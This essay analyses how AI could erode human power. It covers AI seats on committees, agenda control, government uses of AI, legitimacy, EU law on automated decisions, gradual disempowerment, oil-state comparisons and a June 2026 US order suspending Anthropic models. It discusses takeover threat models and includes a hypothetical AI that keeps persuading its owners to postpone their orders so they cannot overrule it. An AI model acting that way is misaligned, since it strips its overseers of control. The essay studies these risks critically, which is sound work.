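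They describe three ways AI could reduce people's power. People may lose their places in the deciding group, AI systems may gain places in it, or AI may control which options the group sees. In the first case, the committee might shrink from five people to three without any AI gaining a vote, and two people could then settle everything.

### When AI gets a vote

Suppose instead that AI systems replace members of the committee one at a time. The last column of the table shows how often the AI members would decide the result if they always voted the same way and each person was equally likely to vote yes or no.

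| AI members (of five) | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only | Votes the AI members settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 75% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 100% |

On a committee of three people and two AIs that decides by majority, nine of the ten possible three-member majorities include an AI. This count overstates the AIs' power, because the three people win whenever they agree. They would all agree only a quarter of the time if they voted at random, but if they agreed on 80% of votes, the AIs would settle only the other 20%.

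A third AI member changes the committee much more, because the AI members can now win without any person's support. If they vote independently, the two people's votes can still change the result. But if they are copies of one model and always vote alike, they act as one member with three of the five votes. This AI bloc is then the only minimal decisive coalition, and the two people can't change any result.

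This is a small version of the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, including taxes, wars and court cases. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse this end state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. None of these would stop a parliament from abolishing the AI seats on a single committee, provided that people still controlled the parliament.

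The number of minimal coalitions can mislead without the other measures. A committee that requires unanimity has only one such coalition, made up of all its members, and each member can block any proposal. A human dictator is also a single minimal coalition. The end state therefore amounts to government by AI only if its single minimal coalition consists of AI systems.

The voting rule also matters. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider setting a minimum level of human presence in the decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as military force. Suppose the committee has two AI members and needs four of its five votes to act. Every decisive coalition then includes at least two people, which would satisfy most such requirements. But each also includes at least one AI, so the people can't make a decision by themselves, although they can block one.

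### Choosing what people vote on

AI can also decide the outcome of a vote without voting, by controlling which options reach the people who choose. This is agenda control, which Boudreaux calls the subtlest of the three routes.

Suppose a committee of five people has to pick one of ten proposals for an empty site. Given all ten, three members would vote for a library and two for a car park. If the library were not among the proposals, two of its supporters would vote for a school and the third for the car park.

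To save the committee time, an AI cuts the ten proposals to three: the car park, the school and a warehouse that nobody wants. The car park wins by three votes to two. The members debated a real disagreement, and each of the ten possible three-member majorities still consists of people, but the AI determined the result by leaving out the library.

Screening can affect the result even more when the members agree with each other. If all five rank the proposals in the same order, they will vote unanimously for their eighth choice when the shortlist contains only their eighth, ninth and tenth. An AI that chose the shortlist could therefore get any result except their bottom two. The best proposal on a random shortlist would on average rank between their second and third choices. Careless screening therefore does the committee little harm, but screening can do a lot of harm if the AI has a preference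 of its own and knows the members' preferences.

People have long used this kind of power. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. Suppose the voters want to spend $10 million on schools and dislike overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the proposal would leave the schools with $4 million, the official can get nearly $16 million approved, but no more than $11 million if it would leave them with $9 million. The worse the result of rejection, the more power the proposer has, so people who could no longer draft a workable budget without AI would be in a weak position to reject one that AI proposed.

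Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate would not help in the library case, because the committee never saw a recommendation it could reject. The committee could do better by reviewing two of the seven discarded proposals at random, which would give it a 29% chance of finding the library. If the AI left out one popular proposal in each of five decisions and the committee ran the same check each time, it would have an 81% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the members can recognise a good proposal.

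People could also try to control the AI that sets the agenda. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory to this problem. It argues that the public, or groups representing it, should have a say in whether to build a system at all, what data to train it on, how to label that data and what objective to give it. A small number of people now make most of these choices. The paper does not propose specific procedures or test the framework on a real system. But it shows that an AI that screens proposals for a committee already reflects somebody's earlier decisions about what counts as a good proposal.

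### What have governments given AI to do?

Governments have so far used AI mostly to prepare decisions. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law on replacing stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it had chosen the subject, but ChatGPT wrote the text and added a deadline for the city to replace a meter. He revealed this only after the law passed, so the other elected councillors did not know they were voting on a chatbot's text.

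In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to draft laws and track their effects, and it expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Two months later it said that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. In all these cases people kept the formal authority. How much real authority they kept depends on how often they would have decided differently without the AI, and nobody has measured this.

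Software has more direct power over individual cases. Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* describes COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and informs sentencing and parole in some US courts. The paper cites research that found COMPAS prioritises preventing new offences over avoiding unnecessary detention. A judge who sees only a risk score may not realise that someone has already made this value judgement. When a defendant in Wisconsin challenged the use of COMPAS, the state's supreme court allowed it but acknowledged that the program was opaque.

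Automated benefit decisions have gone badly wrong even without AI. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used a program that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have been overpaid. The agency then demanded the money back. In 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 of these debts. The program had power over claimants because officials let its results stand unless the claimant could disprove them, not because it had better information.

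In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. A clinician has to confirm each refusal and has formal authority to overrule the AI. But the companies earn a share of the savings, so a clinician who works for one has an employer that profits when she agrees with the AI's refusals.

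### Albania's AI minister

The best-known case is Diella, which Albania launched as a chatbot in January 2025 and made a minister that September. Tirana Times (2025) reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as overseeing all public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". The president's decree gave Rama responsibility for Diella, so a person holds the formal authority.

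More than a year later, Diella was not yet deciding who won contracts. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) noted in August that the government had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. In October the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a notice from the government's information agency, MIA.

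On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new centralised purchasing system. The public broadcaster's headline for Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, says that "Minister Diella" presented it. But MIA's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* quotes Rama as saying that Diella was still being prepared for its part in the process, and summarises him as saying that humans would still make the decisions.

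The planned work could still give Diella a lot of influence. Rama said it would oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. A specification determines who can bid. If it requires an ambulance with a feature that only one manufacturer offers, the officials who later choose the winner have only one candidate. Rama presented it as good news that 23% of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. The figure also means that for nearly a quarter of contracts, the terms of the tender mattered more than the choice between bidders.

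It is also unclear who would exercise this influence. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* points out that the government had not published how the software would work. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. The investigation is continuing, and the contract for Diella is not among the tenders under suspicion. But someone who could secretly adjust an AI minister's software could steer contracts while others blamed or praised the machine. In that case people would be governing through AI, as the elite does in Kaczynski's second scenario.

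### Would people prefer AI to politicians?

Voters could choose to give AI formal power, and some surveys suggest many would consider it. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of respondents in Britain and 60% in the United States were against.

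The wording probably raised support, because it offered fewer politicians as well as more AI. Two years earlier, the same university had asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a doubling in two years. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about 60% of Americans said AI should play no role in deciding how to govern the country, though most accepted its use in detecting benefit fraud.

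People can also answer a survey without having to act on what they say. In Britain's 2024 general election, a businessman stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to let an AI, informed by conversations with voters, shape his decisions in Parliament. He received 179 votes. Minor independents rarely do well, so this is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests that people who are annoyed with politicians won't readily vote for a machine.

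None of these questions covered the kinds of influence that governments are actually giving to AI. Someone who would refuse to give an AI a seat in parliament might not mind if it drafted bills, and might never find out that it had.

### Does knowing better give AI a right to rule?

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), argued that knowing more about politics does not give anyone the right to command everyone else. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better. But his reply to a would-be expert ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may be right that her patient should stop smoking, but she has no right to lock him in a room until he does.

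Governments can lock people up, and Estlund thinks such power needs a justification that all qualified (roughly, all reasonable) points of view could accept. Rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A group of experts might also share a bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good, even if nobody can identify the bias.

The first problem would remain even if an AI proved its skill in public. Nobody could reasonably dispute a long record of accurate inflation forecasts, for example, but that record would not settle whether to prioritize reducing inflation or unemployment, so reasonable people could still reject the AI as a ruler. Estlund's worry about hidden biases applies to AI at least as much, since one company's training choices could affect every copy of a model.

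Estlund's position is harder to maintain if the gap in ability becomes very large, because he defends democracy partly on the grounds that it tends to make better decisions than chance. If elected governments prevented half of all avoidable famines and an AI could prevent nearly all of them, Estlund could still say that the AI had no right to command. But upholding that principle would mean deaths that the AI could have prevented, and many people would want to follow its advice anyway.

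In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argued that a public decision process is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Algorithms too complex for people to follow limit both, so relying on them threatens legitimacy even if the results are good. He considered resisting such systems or accommodating them, for example through human review or technology that improves people's abilities. He doubted that either response would succeed without giving up other things people value.

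Few citizens understand how their government sets interest rates or calculates taxes now, and *Don't Tread on Me* concedes that opacity in government is not new, since bureaucracies are complex and some decisions are secret. But a court or a parliamentary inquiry can question the officials responsible, each of whom should be able to explain part of the decision. If no person can explain why an AI recommended something, an inquiry will learn only that everyone followed the recommendation.

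Estlund and Danaher's claims about who should govern don't settle who will, which is the subject of the inferiority argument. A minister can fully agree with *Democratic Authority* and still approve whatever an AI drafts because she expects its draft to be better than hers. Estlund and Danaher's arguments can affect who governs only by changing what people do, for instance by persuading voters to demand laws against AI decisions. Officials have other reasons to listen to such demands, at least as long as the state needs its citizens' work and taxes.

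Estlund's question about what makes someone boss applies to an AI with a vote in cabinet, but hardly to one that drafts bills or shortens lists, because that AI doesn't claim to be boss. Public hostility to AI rulers might therefore keep AI out of office without much reducing its influence. Danaher's objection still applies to these less visible uses, because it depends on whether people can follow and take part in the process, whoever holds the office.

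### The right to a human decision

Europe has the best-known laws on this subject. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

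The word "solely" could make the right worthless if any click by an employee counted as human involvement, but courts have not allowed this. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes the case of four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

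In 2023 the EU's highest court went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to grant a loan. The lender has the formal authority, but this ruling, like the earlier one, was based on real authority, meaning what actually determined the outcome.

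The rule may soon become weaker. In its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed changing the test for when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. Turki explains that an automated decision could then count as necessary even if a human could make it instead. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, this change would have strengthened the company's position in the Uber case. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

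Member states seemed reluctant to accept the changes to Article 22. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft dropped them. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October, and the European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November. The Council and Parliament still had to negotiate a final text, so the original Article 22 remained in force in late 2026.

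Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, was due to apply to many of those systems from August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment delayed this just before the deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

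Once Article 14 applies, the people overseeing an AI system will have to be able to override or stop it, not just sign off on its decisions. If police use AI to identify someone from a distance by face or other physical features, two people generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

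These rules can stop an employer from passing off a powerless clerk as the decision-maker, but they can't make a reviewer better informed than the AI. An official with time, training, full access to the file and freedom to refuse meets any reasonable legal standard of oversight. But if the AI is usually right when they disagree, she will sensibly follow it, and it will have most of the real authority. The law still protects the ability to take decisions back, because there is a trained person in the job who can start refusing the AI's recommendations if she notices it getting worse.

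The United States has no comparable federal law. *Don’t Tread on Me* proposes one that would require an identifiable official to review life-altering AI decisions and record the reasons for approving or rejecting them. It also proposes that federal agencies publish lists of the AI systems they use, along with the criteria those systems apply and how to appeal their decisions. Having to give written reasons would at least make it harder for an official to approve a decision without reading the file, unless the official had an AI write the reasons.

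European rules mostly don't cover agenda control. A job applicant whom software rejects before any recruiter sees her name may be able to invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, because the rejection is a decision about a person. The article doesn't apply when software leaves a policy off a minister's list of options, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include drafting legislation. A parliament's own rules could partly fill this gap by requiring ministers to publish the options an AI discarded along with those it recommended.

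## Would people keep power if AI did nearly all the work?

Laws that protect human authority last only while somebody has a reason to enforce them. Governments now need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives officials reasons to listen to the public even between elections. If AI did nearly all the work, most of those reasons would weaken. People could still keep power, because the most capable have never reliably held it.

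### Weak masters and able servants

In March 1890 Kaiser Wilhelm II forced out his chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, who had unified Germany and directed its foreign policy ever since. Wilhelm was 31, had reigned for less than two years and was a much worse statesman, but he had the right to choose the chancellor. Shareholders can also replace the head of an airline that none of them could run.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects people to keep this kind of power over AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be better scientists than the person directing them, and says that "we will still be their boss". He has also argued that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate traits. Politicians often have advisers smarter than they are, most of whom don't want the top job. LeCun expects people to design AI with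 the same lack of ambition.

That last step is a prediction about engineering, and the comparison with human staff can't establish it. Bosses have also never relied only on their servants' modesty. The Kaiser was a weaker man than Bismarck, but Germany's constitution let him appoint the chancellor, the army was loyal to him, and he had a general, Leo von Caprivi, ready to take over from Bismarck. Bismarck also owed his authority to the monarchy, so he would have gained little by destroying it.

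Where these protections were missing, able servants sometimes took over. The kings of the Franks were figureheads for decades while officials called mayors of the palace ran the kingdom and led its armies. In 751 one of these mayors, Pepin, sent the king to a monastery and took the crown. In Egypt in 1250, the sultan's slave soldiers, the Mamluks, killed him, and Mamluk sultans then ruled for more than 250 years. In Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, a much abler agent makes most of the decisions with or without such protections. The protections determine whether the principal can still remove the agent.

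At present AI is closer to Bismarck, whom the Kaiser could dismiss, than to the Mamluks, slave soldiers who seized power in Egypt. Companies own the systems, human police and soldiers enforce the law, several firms sell competing models, and every model needs people to maintain its computers and power supply. None of these protections comes from human intelligence, but none is guaranteed to survive if AI takes over the work. Robots that maintained the data centres would make AI less dependent on people, and a robot army would make governments rely more on AI to enforce the law.

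### Living among companies

People also live among organisations far more competent than any individual. No patient could develop a drug as well as a pharmaceutical company, but patients don't usually think of drug companies as their government. Courts can fine a company, customers can leave it, and its employees may refuse to break the law or may report violations.

Companies have governed people where these limits were weak. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the British East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and the company's private army left Bengal's people unable to refuse. The company later ruled much of India, until the British government, which was stronger and had its own reasons to act, took over in 1858.

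Even an ordinary company can use its competence to change the rules that bind it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. The comparison with companies therefore shows that people can live alongside superior organisations without losing power, provided they have a state strong enough to restrain those organisations and some influence over that state. It is less reassuring about AI that runs the companies and much of the state.

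### Would managing the machines remain human work?

The economist Patrick Francois accepts that machines may one day do every task better than people. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (Francois, 2019), he argues that people would still have to manage the machines, because society's goals keep changing and nobody can write them down once and for all.

Francois expects that keeping machines' goals in line with what people want will take an enormous amount of human labour, especially in societies that give everyone a say. Suppose that in 2035 people instruct machines to maximise human welfare. The machines run the economy and redesign themselves with that goal, giving no weight to animals except where they are useful to humans. By 2050 people have learned more about animal minds, or have changed their values, and want other mammals to count too. Somebody has to find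 out what the machines are doing to animals, explain it to citizens who know little about the technology, work out what the public now wants and change the instruction.

He also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can always combine people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. A machine therefore can't simply calculate what society wants, however intelligent it is. People have to settle that through politics, and keep settling it as they change their minds.

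This is a good reason for people to keep managing machines, but it doesn't show that they will be able to. Francois assumes that fail-safes will stop any machine that turns against human welfare, so he sets aside the case that worries many other writers. He also accepts that no human will fully understand what the machines are doing. The people who report on the machines would need AI's help, and whoever prepares those reports has some control over which changes the public thinks to ask for.

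Machines could also take over more of the management than Francois allows. People could instruct them in 2035 to follow whatever the public wants at any given time, and let them run the surveys and explain the choices. Citizens would still supply the values, but perhaps only by answering a few questions a year. That could be enough to keep control if their answers changed what the machines did and citizens could check this independently, but it would not provide work for many people.

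### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues explain why even well-designed arrangements of this kind might not last. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, these systems depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

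AI would weaken both. In the economy, people have money to spend mostly because they can do useful work, and their spending guides what companies produce. When the paper came out in January 2025, consumers accounted for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers had received about 60% of its income for over a century. If AI did the work, wages would stop supplying most of that money. Strikes would also lose their force, because employers could replace the strikers with AI.

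States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government collects 30% of whatever people earn. It gains financially from educating a child if

*0.3 × extra lifetime earnings > cost of schooling*

If schooling a child costs the government $150,000 and raises the child's later earnings by $1 million, the government gets back $300,000 in taxes. If AI does most paid work and schooling raises earnings by only $100,000, the government gets back $30,000 and loses $120,000 on each child. Parents would still want schools and could vote for them, but the government would no longer gain financially from funding them.

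The same change would weaken protest. A strike by a third of workers cuts a government's income by 30% if people's work supplies 90% of its revenue, but by only 2% if their work supplies 6%. Even dictators now need human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated forces and surveillance to remove that check too, and help states stop unrest before it spreads.

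Their account of culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to die out too. If AI systems increasingly wrote, selected and passed on ideas among themselves, harmful ideas could outlast the people they harmed. People might also enjoy more art and entertainment than ever but have little influence over their culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are producing remarkable work but are marginal in their own countries.

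### How one loss could lead to another

If wages collapsed, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also change who depends on whom. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs them to prosper. If citizens lived on government payments instead, they would be more vulnerable politically, because they could no longer answer a threat to cut those payments by threatening to withhold their taxes.

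A company that earns more by replacing its workers with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits on AI, and the resulting laws may let it earn still more. This can happen without anyone planning to disempower people, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies, including taxes on AI's earnings, required human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit prevents, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Competition between firms already creates this incentive, and competition between countries could add to it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people from losing power.

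Even people who own the machines, rather than relying on wages or benefits, could lose power. The paper cites Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrialists despite starting out much richer. If landowners held 90% of a country's wealth and their wealth grew by 1% a year, industrialists whose 10% grew by 5% a year would be richer after 57 years. If the industrialists' wealth grew by 30% a year, they would be richer after nine. Ordinary people could avoid the landowners' fate by owning shares in the AI companies, but they would also need courts to protect those shares and some way to influence what the companies did.

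The argument's weak point is how much it attributes to economic usefulness. Retired people produce little that a government can tax and don't serve in its army, yet in many rich democracies pensions are among the largest items of public spending. Retired people have kept this support partly because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the government still needs, and that those workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has yet had to support a population made up almost entirely of people whose work it didn't need.

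### What can oil states tell us?

The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, while the government can use its oil money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Drago and Laine (2025) make this comparison central to *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to stop investing in ordinary people, much as some oil-rich rulers do.

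The record of oil states is more mixed than this suggests. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

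*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI, says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's figures make that very hard to believe. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still provide good hospitals.

Oman is a less reassuring example if its ruler spent on welfare because he feared revolt. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers decide how much to spend on welfare according to the threats they see to their own survival. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s, which gave him a strong reason to win people over. An AI-run police force that made revolt hopeless would remove that motive for generosity.

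Norway is a more hopeful example. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and its people still choose their government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand avoided this harm. This suggests that people are more likely to keep power if they settle who controls AI's income while governments still need them. But Norway still relies on human soldiers and officials, so its example doesn't show that a democracy could withstand losing them as well.

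Some problems in oil states also have causes other than rulers neglecting taxpayers. *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026) explains that a resource boom can raise the value of a country's currency and draw workers out of manufacturing. Other exports then become too expensive to sell abroad. Poverty in an oil state is therefore weaker evidence for the political argument than it seems.

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and have almost no political rights, while citizens, whose work the economy needs much less, receive generous benefits. This shows that doing the work doesn't guarantee power, so AI might do most of the work without gaining power over people. But the citizens can't vote their rulers out either, which suggests that people could live comfortably on the income from AI and still be disempowered.

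Drago and Laine propose the share of government revenue that comes from companies as a warning sign that anyone could check. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They expect other governments to move towards the oil states' figures as AI companies replace workers as the main source of tax. The measure has limits, since Norway's government gets much of its money from oil and still answers to its voters.

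They also give two reasons why AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out eventually, so rulers have some reason to prepare their people for other work. An oil state also needs human soldiers and officials, but a state with advanced AI might not.

### Do people have to approve every decision to stay in control?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable AI system does not automatically become powerful. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and point out that people today have far more of it than their ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, even though their brains are much the same. On this view, AI adds to people's power as long as people decide what it can access. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore focus more on keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power than on giving powerful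 systems the right goals.

They agree that having a person approve every action usually fails, because the reviewer starts approving actions without really checking them or the company loses to a less careful rival. But they describe many other kinds of control. A company can give an AI access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and have it stop automatically when it crosses a limit. None of these requires the people in charge to be better at the task than the AI.

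Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the change to be slow. Factories took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That estimate predates the agents that now write much of the world's software, so it is a poor guide to the current pace. But reorganising work is still slow in many industries, particularly those where mistakes kill people.

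Slow adoption is a better answer to the argument from speed than to the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People could still lose their power over forty years, although they would have more elections in which to stop the loss.

The deeper disagreement is about whether people with AI will stay as capable as AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will in most areas, though not in chess, because many real decisions involve luck that intelligence can't remove. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments so far don't refute the prediction about persuasion, since most of them measured opinions that people could change without giving anything up. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, which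 makes it doubtful that people with AI will keep up on tasks where AI is already ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis. This leaves a large gap in their reply, because soldiers' ability to refuse orders is one of the main protections that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), he argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how each loss of influence makes the next more likely but says too little about the social mechanisms that could counteract this. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements, and change the course of a technology before it arrives. A widely believed prediction that AI will take over could even prevent a takeover, if it frightened enough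 voters into stopping AI's development.

Jedlička points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did. He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while China's government can restrict both the technology and public discussion of it.

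This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats disempowerment as the natural result of current trends. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but mostly to explain why AI would make them fail. A movement that succeeded early, while employers still needed workers and armies still needed soldiers, could prevent the conditions that would make later movements powerless.

Resistance can fail, though, as the Luddites' did. Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, that a failed revolt could strengthen the people it opposed, and that some of his possible futures end much as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. Also, if one country limited AI and its rivals grew much richer and better armed, its citizens might keep control of a state that could no longer protect them.

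### Rule by AI or by the people who own it?

Most people could lose power to those who control AI rather than to AI itself. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, retells an animated story in which a superintelligent yogurt solves America's problems and ends up with supreme power. Viewers usually take the yogurt to represent AI. Carvalho suggests it also represents the people who will control AI, and thinks they may be the more pressing danger.

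Elites have always needed other people to work, fight and invent things for them. Carvalho fears that once AI and robots could do all this, elites would have no reason to keep paying for public schools or to support a basic income, and might come to see no reason for the rest of the population to exist. He presents this as unlikely but catastrophic.

Francois raises a similar worry. Once machines invent their own successors, a society could share out the machines' profits without slowing growth, because it would no longer need to reward human inventors. But the last human owners would probably fight to keep their wealth and power. He notes that the Soviet elite ruled for decades after losing its people's cooperation, even without intelligent robots. The countries that lead in AI might find sharing hardest, since part of their success comes from not taxing innovators heavily.

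Rule by AI and rule by its owners could look much the same, because in both cases most people would have little influence and AI would make nearly all the decisions. The difference is whether the owners can get their way when they want something the AI would not have chosen. They rule if they can give it a new goal, find out whether it obeyed, and replace it if it didn't. But AI rules the owners along with everyone else if they only ever approve what it recommends and could not survive without it.

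Suppose five people own the AI that runs a country, and they tell it to stop building data centres and build palaces instead. If it does, the five are in charge. If it persuades them each year that the palaces should wait, and they have no independent way to check its reasons, their ownership gives them little power. Their wealth would not show whether they held power, because a figurehead can also live in luxury.

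Rule by owners could also turn into rule by AI. A dictator with a human army has thousands of officers who distrust one another, which makes it hard for them to plot against him. If he replaced them all with copies of one AI system, he would no longer have to fear his generals, but he would depend completely on that one system, which would have no rivals. He would then be more like the last Frankish king than the Kaiser. A small group would also have fewer people to check what the AI was doing than a whole society would.

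### The June 2026 withdrawal

An order in June 2026 showed that the US government had power over AI at the time. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

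Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it. The letter gave no details, though the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other companies' public models could find them too. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the department had lifted the restrictions after a review. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

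The officials had legal authority over a company that could switch the models off, so they did not have to outthink the models. This is strong evidence that people, and the US government in particular, could still take an advanced AI system away from its users on the day they decided to. It supports LeCun's claim that a less capable boss can give the orders, at least for now.

The shutdown is much weaker evidence that people will keep this power, because every protection that helped the Kaiser was in place. The law was on the government's side, and human officials could enforce it. Customers could switch to other companies' models or to Anthropic's older ones. Fable 5 was also new, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that either model tried to prevent the shutdown, so the episode didn't test whether people could overrule a system that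 resisted being shut down.

An order to turn off an AI model would be harder to give if hospitals, tax offices and the army all depended on it and nothing could replace it. Officials would have to weigh the danger of leaving it on against the deaths and disorder that turning it off would cause, and they might need the same model to estimate both.

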